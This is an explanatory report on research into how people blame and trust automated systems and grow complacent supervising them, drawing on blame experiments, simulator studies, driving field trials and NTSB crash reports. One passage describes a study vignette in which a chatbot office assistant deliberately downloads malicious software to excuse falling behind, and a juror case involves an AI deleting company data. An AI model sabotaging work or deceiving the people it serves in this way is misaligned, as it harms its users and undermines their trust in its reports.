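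It is less clear whether a worse outcome widens the gap in blame between machines and humans. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, describe an experiment by Hong in which 248 people blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver, especially if the victim died. But *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, with 396 participants, found that severity did not change the differences in blame between types of vehicle. Its participants blamed the manufacturer and the government heavily for crashes of fully autonomous cars, and the user little. Experiments in China and South Korea, reported in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, suggest that users still get more blame than passengers in ordinary taxis, who have no more control over the driving.

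People do not always judge machines more harshly than humans. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, Jones, Morgan and colleagues (2024) used six crash scenarios, each with a human or an autonomous driver but otherwise identical. In five of them, people blamed the autonomous vehicle more and trusted it less. In the sixth, the pattern sharply reversed, and a follow-up experiment traced the reversal to how far a human driver could have foreseen the incident. The researchers conclude that people blame whichever driver they think should have been able to prevent the crash, based on stereotypes about what humans and machines do well, rather than holding machines to a higher standard in general. If so, blame should shift as people learn what the cars can do.

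In some other fields, people judge machines less harshly. Manoli and colleagues cite an experiment by Stuart and Kneer in which 513 people blamed an AI system less than a human or a corporation for a harmful decision. They also note that people seem less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm is responsible.

A company that sells self-driving cars mainly as life-savers may face more anger after a death than one that sells them as convenient. Shariff and colleagues point to research by Koehler and Gershoff (2003) on betrayal aversion, the strong dislike of harm from something meant to protect. The experiments did not involve cars. In one, people awarded higher punitive damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. In another, people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing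 harm.

### Seeing a machine make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested how people respond to errors they see for themselves, with real money at stake. In their first study, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and forecast how well past applicants had done. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data. Before the paid round, participants saw the model's results on 15 applicants, their own results, both or neither. Each person then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus.

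People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. They also had less confidence in it, about 2.6 on a 5-point scale compared with 3.1. Seeing their own errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in their own forecasts, even though those errors were larger than the model's. Choosing their own forecasts cost people money, because the model's would have earned an average of $1.78 and their own $1.38.

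Across five studies, people who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it beat the human. This meets the definition of an overreaction if the benchmark is choosing the more accurate forecaster.

The effect was weaker in a task where the model had a larger advantage. People forecast how American states ranked by number of airline passengers, and their error was about twice the model's. In a study of 410 people, those who had seen the model outperform people were not significantly less likely to choose it than those who had not seen it perform. In a repeat with 1,036 people, those who had seen the model outperform people were significantly less likely to choose it.

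These results seem to conflict with the button-pressing experiments by Hertwig and colleagues, in which experience made people more willing to run a small risk of a large loss. The difference is probably due to how often people saw failures. The admissions model missed by an average of about 23 percentile points, so people saw it err repeatedly, whereas a rare loss usually does not appear in a short series of trials. Familiarity could therefore reduce people's confidence in a chatbot they catch in small mistakes every day, but give them too much confidence in robotaxis after 100 uneventful rides.

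Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied how seeing an algorithm err affects people's willingness to use it, but "algorithm aversion" has come to mean a general dislike of algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore point out in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) that other researchers cite the 2015 paper as if it were about how often people use algorithms in general. In that paper, people who had not seen how the model performed were more confident in it than in their own forecasts. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey also found, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly, which a robotaxi passenger cannot do.

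Trust also depends on the kind of mistake an AI makes. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) reproduces the abstract of a study in which people expected AI to find the same tasks hard that humans do. They read too much into an AI's failures at tasks that are easy for people and its successes at tasks that are difficult for them. A driverless car that stops for a harmless plastic bag may therefore lose more trust than it should, because a human driver would know the bag was harmless.

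### From one system to all the others

After an AI system fails, people often expect other AI systems to fail too. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, studied this in 13 experiments with 3,724 participants, mostly about government services such as unemployment and disability benefits. Participants learned of a failure by one algorithm or one human official, then judged a different algorithm or official. They generalised from the algorithm's failure more than from the human's. The loss of trust could also make people less inclined to apply for public services, even though the system they would deal with had not failed.

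Longoni and colleagues attribute the difference to people's tendency to see members of groups they do not belong to as alike. When 300 people rated how much various agents belonged to their own group, on a scale from 1 to 7, algorithms averaged 1.86 and humans 5.34. People who see AI systems as much the same will naturally treat one system's failure as evidence about all of them.

Manoli and colleagues found the same asymmetry for moral judgments, but only under some conditions. In their first study, 720 people read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human, who deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind with work. Readers thought worse of the assistant and of assistants of the same kind in general, and this spillover was about as large for chatbots as for humans. In the second study, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, and readers judged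 all AIs or all humans. The spillover persisted for AIs but disappeared for humans.

The second comparison is slightly uneven, because everyone knows many humans and would hardly change their opinion of humanity over one dishonest assistant. People had far less experience on which to judge "AIs, in general", so one bad example could reasonably affect their opinion more. The story also describes deliberate sabotage, whereas Longoni and colleagues studied accidental failures.

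Neither paper shows that people overreact, because neither sets a benchmark for how far they should generalise. That depends on what the systems have in common. Cars in one fleet usually run the same software, but Longoni and colleagues argue that government algorithms are unlikely to be similar, because agencies develop their own or buy them from different contractors. This argument is weaker for chatbots, since products with different names may use the same language model. Most people cannot tell which systems are related, so a company with a good record may lose public trust after a competitor's accident.

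### When a human shares the controls

People assign blame differently when a human and a machine share the driving, as in partial driving automation. For *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues wrote short stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a backup driver, either of which could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup wrongly swerved. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup failed to intervene, so both had made a mistake.

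When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the human more, by about 17 points on a 100-point scale in two online studies from 2017. They also blamed the machine less if a human was supervising and failed to correct its error. For a fatal error, they gave the car or its maker an average blame rating of 59.5 in that case, compared with 75.6 when the car drove entirely by itself.

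Awad and colleagues warn on this basis that the public may underreact to faults in automated cars. In the first well-known deaths, as in these stories, both the car and the driver made mistakes. Neither Tesla's Autopilot nor the driver braked for a truck in 2016, and both the Uber car and its backup driver reacted too late in 2018. Awad and colleagues note that press coverage focused on the inattentive humans. If juries do the same, manufacturers will be under little pressure to fix the machines.

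The warning needs qualifying, because the gap shrank as the experiments became more realistic. It was 11 points among 375 people who read imitation newspaper articles, but only 2.6 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans who read the same kind of article. The smaller gap is statistically reliable but too small to help much in predicting how juries would decide. *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2021) describes a study that found the opposite for crashes of partly automated cars, where people blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than the human driver.

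Recent evidence on chatbots and other generative AI suggests that people involved with an AI system can still end up with its share of the blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases such as an AI system deleting a company's data. They divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. About 36% gave some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

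The table follows one juror in a case about a leaked manuscript. The middle rows are two reasonable ways to redistribute the AI's 15%.

| Division of fault | Victim | Deploying company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juror's first answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the company took over the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| If everyone's share grew in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
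| Juror's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share moved to the victim or the user, although the company could have taken all of it. In 27%, the victim or the user took more than a proportional share, as in the table. An injured person could then receive less compensation because a machine was involved. But these percentages are based on fewer than 100 answers, and no comparison group answered twice with the AI still on the list, so part of the movement may be ordinary inconsistency.

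If people blame the driver or the victim for a serious accident, their tolerance for the technology could stay high, because they would see the accident as evidence about one careless person rather than about the technology's risks. Robotaxis have no driver to blame, so a crash of similar severity could reduce tolerance for them more.

### How long the reactions last

Almost all of these experiments measured reactions within minutes, so they cannot show how long people stay wary of a machine. To find out, researchers would have to question the same people again weeks or months later, along with a group who had never read about the accident. The size of the first reaction may also be misleading, because in the repeated gambles that Erev describes, a rare loss had its greatest effect only after a delay.

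The experiments also leave out the social amplification that can follow a real accident. Awad and colleagues expect opinion pieces and the views of community leaders to shape the public response, and note that emotional details are known to skew judgments. They think stories may be better for eliciting judgments about other people, such as who deserves blame, than for predicting what participants would do themselves. If so, the findings on blame are more trustworthy than people's statements about which cars they would ride in.

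What people say about machine risks may change quickly once they use the machines. Shariff and colleagues mention many anecdotes of passengers who were nervous before their first trip in a self-driving car, relaxed once inside, and then possibly trusted it too much.

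## Experiments on complacency in people who supervise automation

People who grow comfortable with a machine may also stop watching it. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have measured this directly by letting automated systems fail in simulators, mostly of cockpits and control rooms, and counting the failures that human supervisors miss. The evidence on chatbots is newer and much weaker.

### Steady and unsteady automation

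Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simple flight simulation on a desktop computer in four 30-minute sessions. In the main task, participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine watched the engine gauges for malfunctions. Sometimes the routine missed a malfunction, and the participant had to notice it. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

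People supervising an automated routine whose reliability varied caught 82% of the malfunctions it missed, while people supervising one with constant reliability caught 33%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

This result is more likely due to the routines' predictability than to the number of failures. People can settle into a fixed way of dividing their attention when a routine always performs the same, whereas a routine that keeps getting better and worse gives them reasons to check it. Both groups had about as many failures to find on average, because the constant routines were either good or poor and the changeable routine alternated between those two levels.

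When people had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. They were therefore able to monitor the automation, but stopped when they had other tasks because those tasks needed their hands and eyes. For this reason, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain complacency mainly in terms of attention. They found it in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

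Real systems fail much less often than the ones in this experiment, where even the better routine missed about one malfunction in eight. Participants therefore had many chances to learn that it was fallible, while people who supervise a good autopilot have hardly any.

### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output instead of examining the evidence oneself. It produces omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which they act on a wrong recommendation. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that it overlaps with complacency, because in both cases people withdraw attention from information they could have checked.

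A group of psychologists in Berlin studied complacency with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something breaks, an automated aid offers a diagnosis. For most faults, participants can verify the diagnosis by opening two to four readings, and the software records which ones they open. At some point the aid gives a wrong diagnosis. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reviews two of these studies, in which 21% and 75% of participants followed the wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not opened all the necessary readings, and few participants who had done so made the error.

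Manzey and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 56 engineering students worked either by hand or with one of three aids. One aid only diagnosed faults, another also listed what to do, and the most automated one carried out the repair once the student confirmed it. Students generally performed better and found the work easier with an aid. Complacency and automation bias appeared with all three aids, so leaving students more of the work did not keep them alert. Only the most automated aid made it harder for students to take over when it broke down.

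The second experiment suggested that people accept wrong advice in different ways. Some do not check it fully, and some see that the readings contradict it but discount them. Others open the right readings without taking in what they show, which Manzey and colleagues compare to "looking but not seeing". This last error is a problem for any rule that requires a person to approve a machine's decisions, because the records would show that the person had checked.

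### The first failure and practice failures

People become more careful after they notice a failure. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with the diagnostic aid before it failed, and whether this was the first or second failure they had seen. Failures affected both trust and checking more than correct recommendations did. People who have a choice often abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, but supervisors usually have to keep working with the machine, so their trust has time to recover. In a 1992 experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray with a simulated pasteurisation plant, operators' trust fell after a fault and recovered gradually over later trials.

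The rarity of failures could explain why people become complacent even if each failure affects trust much more than each success does. Suppose that each correct recommendation raises trust by one unit and each failure lowers it by 20. Trust will still rise on average with any aid that fails less than once in 21 uses. If the aid fails once in 1,000 uses, trust recovers within 20 uses and then rises for another 979. The units are invented, and experiments that last a few hours cannot establish how long caution lasts in a job. But even a strong reaction to each failure would leave people trusting a very reliable system most of the time.

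Trainers could try to prevent this by making the automation fail during practice. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some of their 24 participants experience missed alarms in training and only told the others that failures might occur. The first group relied less blindly on the alarm afterwards and made fewer omission errors. But they were no more careful with the aid's diagnoses and followed wrong ones just as often.

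This lesson was surprisingly narrow, given that participants in Longoni and colleagues' experiments lost trust in one algorithm after hearing about the failure of another. Perhaps people generalize their opinions about machines more easily than their habits of checking them. With only 24 people, the study may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. In the Berlin studies, though, people who had never seen the aid fail were the most inclined to skip verification, so seeing failures during training probably reduces the problem without removing it.

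### Airline pilots' thoughts and skills

Airline pilots are a hard test for the theory because they have long training and know that people are relying on them. In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) had 18 of them fly a Boeing 747 simulator and asked every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots using more automation spent more time thinking ahead about the flight (56% of answers, against 29% with less automation), as the automation's designers had hoped. Thoughts unrelated to the flight were about equally common at both levels.

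How well the flight was going made more difference. Pilots were thinking about something else 21% of the time when they were on course to meet their assigned altitude and speed, but only 7% of the time when they were about to miss them. This fits the idea that people relax when things go well. It also means that pilots are most distracted when they see no sign of trouble, which is when an unexpected failure would occur.

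In *Vigilance impossible*, a later study, Casner and Schooler (2015) gave 16 pilots the job of monitoring while another pilot flew. Airlines created this role after a 1972 crash in which a crew busy with a faulty indicator light did not notice that the plane was descending. The monitoring pilot has to call out as the plane approaches each assigned altitude. The 16 pilots missed 25% of these calls, even with an experimenter sitting behind them, and only one pilot made all of them. They made 42% of the calls that came due while they were busy with another duty, such as talking to air traffic control, and 82% of the rest. On some of these flights the other pilot used no automation, so part of the problem is that watching anyone work is difficult.

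Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) also tested the same pilots' flying skills in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls reasonably well, although only two of the 16 ever practised with all the automation off. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles. Without the flight computer, only one pilot made no significant errors during the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing. Seven misjudged where to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

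The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings for instrument failures and then introduced three faults. When an altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but the five who never looked at the other altimeters all strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 followed the readings until the stall warning went off. Half of the pilots set off the warning four times or more.

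Pilots with a larger share of unrelated thoughts made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who don't follow what the automation is doing lose the ability to do it themselves. That is plausible, but the study had no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group who flew without automation, so weaker pilots may just daydream more. Whether manual skills survive is also unsettled. *Flying the Needles* (2016), a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, concludes that automation erodes fine-motor flying skills too.

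### Checking a chatbot's answers

A chatbot's errors are harder to spot than those of a broken altimeter. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that language models present invented facts in the same fluent and often confident prose as true ones, and that users may take fluency as a sign of reliability. An answer can also be partly right, or concern something, such as a career choice, that has no agreed standard for checking it. Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance as a behavior, such as accepting a wrong answer, and distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude. People may accept answers unchecked to save time even if they don't trust the chatbot very much.

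They also examined 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. The number of reports per year that involved overreliance grew between 2015 and 2025 as companies deployed more AI. These figures cover all kinds of AI and cannot show whether individual users have become less careful, because the number of people using AI also grew enormously.

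Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52.4% to 63.8% and then to 95.7%. Their average rating of its reliability rose from 4.1 to 4.9 on an 8-point scale. They also report that people's confidence in their ability to check answers declined for harder problems, even as most turned to AI for such problems.

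The three surveys are thin evidence of growing complacency. They had 21, 36 and 23 respondents, all volunteers, and some people dropped out while others joined. Students made up 43% of the first group and 61% of the last, so part of the change may come from asking different people. The researchers ran no significance tests and had no comparison group. Above all, the verification question measured confidence, and someone who feels less able to verify an answer may still be trying to. By the third survey, the most common approach to a difficult problem was to think first, then search the internet, and only then ask ChatGPT, which does not look like blind reliance.

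The study measured accuracy on four mathematical problems, which ranged from a simple percentage to an optimisation task. Participants got 95.2% of answers right on the easiest problem and 47.8% on the most complex one, where their belief that they were right exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 percentage points. They were overconfident about hard problems, but these results do not show whether six months of daily use had made them so.

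Hümmer and colleagues suggest that future studies give people AI solutions with deliberate errors and test whether they find the errors. Repeating such a test with the same people over several months would be the chatbot equivalent of the 1993 experiment. For now, the claim that people check chatbots less as they get used to them is based largely on analogy with alarms and gauges, and on users' own accounts.

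### When it makes sense not to check

People who stop checking a reliable system may be using their time well. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that missing a failure doesn't prove complacency, because someone who checks each instrument exactly as often as they should will still miss some failures. Researchers therefore need a standard for how often people should check before calling them complacent.

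Suppose a check costs *c*, the system fails with probability *p*, a check catches a failure with probability *d*, and an uncaught failure does harm *H*. Checking is worthwhile when

*c* < *p* × *d* × *H*

Rearranging this shows that a person should check when the failure rate is above *c* / (*d* × *H*). The table uses invented costs and assumes a check catches 80% of failures.

| What the system handles | Cost of a check | Harm of an uncaught error | Check if errors are more common than |
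|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of a routine email | $0.50 | $5 | 1 in 8 |
| Citation in a court filing | $10 | $20,000 | 1 in 1,600 |
| Altitude of an airliner | $1 | $100 million | 1 in 80 million |

The objection clearly holds for the email and may also hold for some of the laboratory results. In the Berlin simulator, after a wrong repair, the participant had to control the system by hand until a correct repair was finished, which took a minute. Students who skipped the checks may have judged correctly that little was at stake, and it would be a mistake to assume that 21% or 75% of real control-room staff would do the same.

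For the court filing, the lawyer would need to know that errors are rarer than 1 in 1,600. To establish this from experience with 95% confidence, the lawyer would have to check about 4,800 citations in a row and find them all correct. A lawyer who stops checking after 100 learns nothing more about the error rate, because unchecked citations look fine whether or not they are real. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a brief with six citations to cases that did not exist.

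The calculation also changes when someone else suffers the harm. If the lawyer bears only 1% of the $20,000 loss and the client bears the rest, a self-interested lawyer would check only if errors were more common than 1 in 16. Not checking would then be rational for the lawyer even though it was bad for the client. Better training would not help much, but making the lawyer liable for more of the loss might.

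Casner and Schooler's pilots did seem to weigh the effort of monitoring against its benefit to some extent. During the approach, when there were gaps between altitude calls, they tended to let their minds wander when it would not hurt their performance. But during the arrival, which had no such gaps, they daydreamed anyway and missed calls. The 1993 results are also hard to explain by this weighing alone, since people caught far fewer failures when the automation's reliability was constant, even though failures were about as common. Checking may be more useful when reliability keeps changing, but that does not explain why some people open the right readings and fail to take them in, since they take the time to check and get no protection from it.

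### Users and the wider public

Participants in these experiments had the job of watching a machine. Most of the public has no such job, and people who never use a system cannot become complacent in this sense. A country might pay less attention to a technology with a steady record, as participants did to a steady routine, but this is only an analogy, because voters' attention shifts to other political issues rather than to another task such as checking a fuel gauge.

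Complacent users can affect public tolerance more directly through what they buy and how they vote. Someone who no longer reads an AI agent's requests for approval may choose an agent that doesn't ask for approval, or oppose a law that requires agents to ask. Like robotaxi passengers after 100 safe trips, they would be judging from a very favorable sample. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). If each of them asked one question a week and 0.1% of the answers were seriously wrong, 700,000 people would get such an answer every week, but the average user would get one about once every 19 years.

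People who rely heavily on a system may still not accept all its risks. As daily use of AI spread among Hümmer and colleagues' respondents, they came to see it as more reliable, but their average rating of how safely it handles personal data fell from 5.9 to 4.9 out of 8.

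## Complacency among pilots and drivers in daily use

Many drivers pay less attention to the road after a few weeks with partial driving automation, as expected from the laboratory experiments. The evidence comes from field trials in which volunteers chose where to drive and when to use the automation. But these trials had at most 29 drivers and lasted about a month. Although crash investigations examine single trips more closely, they cannot show how common complacency is.

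### Four weeks with a Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by American insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent volunteers a Volvo S90 for four weeks. Its partial automation system, Pilot Assist, requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Cameras filmed the drivers, who knew they were in a study. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) covers ten of them. The longer these drivers used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone.

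IIHS later found errors in the video coding and corrected its figures. The correction in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) puts hands-off driving after a month at 17 times its initial level, which seems to confuse two comparisons. In *Rinse and repeat* (2024), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues analysed the same ten drivers again, along with 19 others. For the original ten, the odds of hands-off driving with Pilot Assist in the last two weeks were 17 times the odds in manual driving, but about 9.6 times the odds with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks.

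Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the 29 drivers into three groups. In the table, "distracted" means doing something that requires the driver's eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming.

| | Before the updates (10 drivers) | Between the updates (10 drivers) | After the updates (9 drivers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's total hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.0 |
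| The same, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |
| Time distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| The same, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Time distracted in manual driving, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| The same, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Both hands off with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| The same, weeks 3–4 | 6.2% | 0.0% | 2.0% |

The 20 drivers who took part before the second update behaved much as theories of complacency predict. At first they were more careful with Pilot Assist than when driving manually, but after two weeks they were distracted more than three times as often as before. The nine who drove after both updates were distracted about a third of the time from the start.

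Those nine may have passed through the cautious stage too quickly for two-week averages to capture it. They used Pilot Assist for about two hours each in the first two weeks, while the ten earliest drivers averaged 16 minutes each over the whole month. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) similarly suggests that frequent driving on roads where the system works well may lead to distraction sooner. But the researchers had also changed the training, which focused mainly on the system's limitations for earlier volunteers and mainly on its benefits for the last nine.

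Some of these percentages are based on very little driving. The ten earliest drivers used Pilot Assist for one hour between them in weeks 3 and 4, so their 6.2% of hands-off time comes to less than four minutes. One or two people could account for most of it. Use also fell in every group. If cautious drivers stopped using the system and relaxed ones continued, average distraction would rise even if no driver became more distracted.

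Drivers may also have stopped thinking about the cameras, which would look like growing complacency. Distraction in manual driving gives a rough check, because forgetting the cameras would increase it too. Among the ten earliest drivers, it rose by about 40%, while distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled, so forgetting the cameras probably explains only part of the change.

According to IIHS, insurance claims offer little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. It therefore has no proven safety benefit to offset drivers' loss of attention, though distraction might matter less when the car is steering.

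### Learning the timing of Tesla's warnings

Drivers also learn how much inattention a system allows. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people, 12 of them men, through their first month using partial automation in a Tesla Model 3. Autopilot monitored attention with a sensor that detected turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected none, the car showed an icon and a flashing blue light, then added warning tones. As a last resort, it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

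The volunteers drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial warnings rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of escalated warnings fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers had learned to respond before the tones started, and after a warning they took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner than in the first week.

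In the seconds around the initial warnings, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points over the month. The shares of time they spent looking away from the road and doing other activities each rose by 9 points. Mueller and colleagues did not analyse whole trips, so drivers may have been more attentive at other times.

The harshest penalty, a lockout, seems to have worked. Nine of the 16 lockouts happened in the first week and only one in the fourth, although a single driver caused 12 of them. But the milder initial warnings drew many drivers' eyes to the screen on which they appeared, so the share of time drivers spent looking at the road fell from 77% just before a warning to 56% during it.

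These drivers learned when to expect the next warning, but that does not help them judge the risk of a crash, such as how likely Autopilot is to miss a truck. Shorter lapses in attention are presumably safer than long ones, but IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) points out that they could become so frequent that the attention between them does little good.

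For newer software, much of the evidence comes from the manufacturer. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) does more of the driving than Autopilot did, but the driver must still watch the road. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of safety figures, covers 513 million lane changes that the software made in North America. The driver-monitoring system had warned 2.5% of drivers in the seven seconds before the change, and Tesla takes this rate as a sign of high attentiveness.

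A low warning rate shows only that drivers passed the system's attention checks, and the Autopilot volunteers became better at passing such checks while looking away more. The figure also doesn't separate new users from experienced ones. One independent study of the software, *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), reports interviews with 17 users, several of whom used it at least 90% of the time. Interviews can reveal why people rely on the software so heavily, but measuring their attention would require cameras and months of observation.

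### Inferring complacency from crash logs

After a fatal crash, investigators have to work out a driver's state of mind mostly from what the car recorded. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reported on the crash in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

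Autopilot had been on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and the wheel sensor detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds of that time. The car showed him seven visual warnings and sounded a chime after six of them, but he always responded before a second, louder chime. His last action was to set the cruising speed to 74 mph, less than two minutes before the crash. He did not brake before the crash. The NTSB concluded that he relied too much on Autopilot and did not understand its limits, based on this pattern and his use of the system on roads for which Tesla had not designed it. Investigators could not determine why he was inattentive.

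His hands were probably on the wheel for longer than the 25 seconds suggest. In the later Autopilot trial, drivers had at least one hand on the wheel at about half of the initial warnings, but were not moving it enough for the sensor to detect. The data from the Williston car also covered only the 42 hours before the crash, so they could not show whether the driver had grown less careful since buying the car the year before or had always driven that way.

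The NTSB recommended that manufacturers stop such systems from working on unsuitable roads and find better ways to detect whether a driver is engaged. Tesla had already tightened its warnings in a September 2016 software update. Before the crash, a driver travelling faster than 45 mph could go up to five minutes without a warning. The update cut this to two or three minutes on major roads and locked drivers out of the steering function for up to an hour if they needed three warnings.

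A second fatal crash showed that knowing about a fault may not keep a driver alert. In March 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot in Mountain View, California, steered out of its lane and into the end of a concrete barrier. The driver had told his family that the car had veered towards the same barrier before. The car's log recorded no hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash, and phone records indicated that a game had been active during the trip. In its 2020 report, the NTSB attributed the driver's failure to react to distraction, probably by the game, and to overreliance on Autopilot. The agency asked for performance standards for driver monitoring, and for phones that block distracting apps while their owner is driving. It also said that Tesla was the only one of six carmakers that had not replied to its 2017 recommendations.

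Replacing the wheel sensor with a camera has not solved the problem. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes from early 2024, in which Fords hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph and killed three people. A camera monitored where the drivers were looking, but the car warned them only after they had looked away for five continuous seconds, enough time to travel over 500 feet at that speed. A brief glance at the road reset the timer, so the driver in San Antonio, Texas, could keep returning to the navigation screen without being warned. In Philadelphia, the driver was probably using a phone, and the camera could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it.

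NTSB blamed overreliance for both crashes, but the Philadelphia driver had also been drinking, so that case is weak evidence of complacency. Ford's driver monitoring was also better than most. *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* found that none of 14 systems met all of IIHS's requirements for monitoring drivers, though Ford's came very close. NTSB now wants Ford's system to count short glances away from the road over a longer period, and regulators to require effective monitoring in all new cars with partial automation.

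By 2020, according to Ian Reagan of IIHS, every investigation of a fatal crash with partial automation that the institute had seen named driver disengagement as a major factor. That does not mean most drivers are disengaged, because attentive drivers usually avoid the crash and so never appear in these reports. Suppose complacent drivers account for a share *q* of all driving with these systems and are *r* times as likely to crash as other drivers. Then

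share of crashes with a complacent driver = *r* × *q* / (*r* × *q* + 1 − *q*)

If 10% of driving is complacent and ten times as dangerous as other driving, 53% of crashes will involve a complacent driver, the same share as if 36% were complacent and only twice as dangerous. Crash reports alone are not enough to distinguish these cases, and the NTSB also doesn't investigate a random sample of crashes.

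### What the crew of Asiana 214 believed

Pilots can also rely on automation that is no longer doing what they expect. On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 with 307 people on board, approached San Francisco too high in clear weather. The airport's radio guidance for the descent was out of service. To descend faster, the captain at the controls selected an autopilot mode called flight level change. But the crew had already entered 3,000 feet as the altitude for a possible aborted landing. The plane was below that altitude, so the autopilot started to climb.

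The captain switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally controls speed, into a "hold" mode that left the levers where they were. He believed the autothrottle would still add power if the plane became too slow. It did not, and the speed fell from the intended 137 knots to about 103. At about 200 feet, the crew realised that they were low and slow, but they tried to abort the landing too late. The plane hit a seawall short of the runway, and three passengers died.

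The NTSB's 2014 report attributed the crew's failure to monitor their speed to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation, so complacency was only part of the cause. The autothrottle worked as Boeing had designed it, but the captain, who was new to the 777, misunderstood the design. The NTSB found that Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had explained it poorly. The captain might have watched the speed more closely if he had been more suspicious of the automation, but he would have known he had to if he had understood the autothrottle's hold mode.

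### Why airlines have contained the problem better

Airlines have several defences against complacency that private drivers lack. A second pilot monitors the first, and both regularly train and are tested in a simulator. In the United States, operators must report accidents and certain serious incidents to the NTSB. Pilots can also report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and usually avoid a penalty if the mistake was unintentional. The industry can therefore learn from lapses that harmed nobody.

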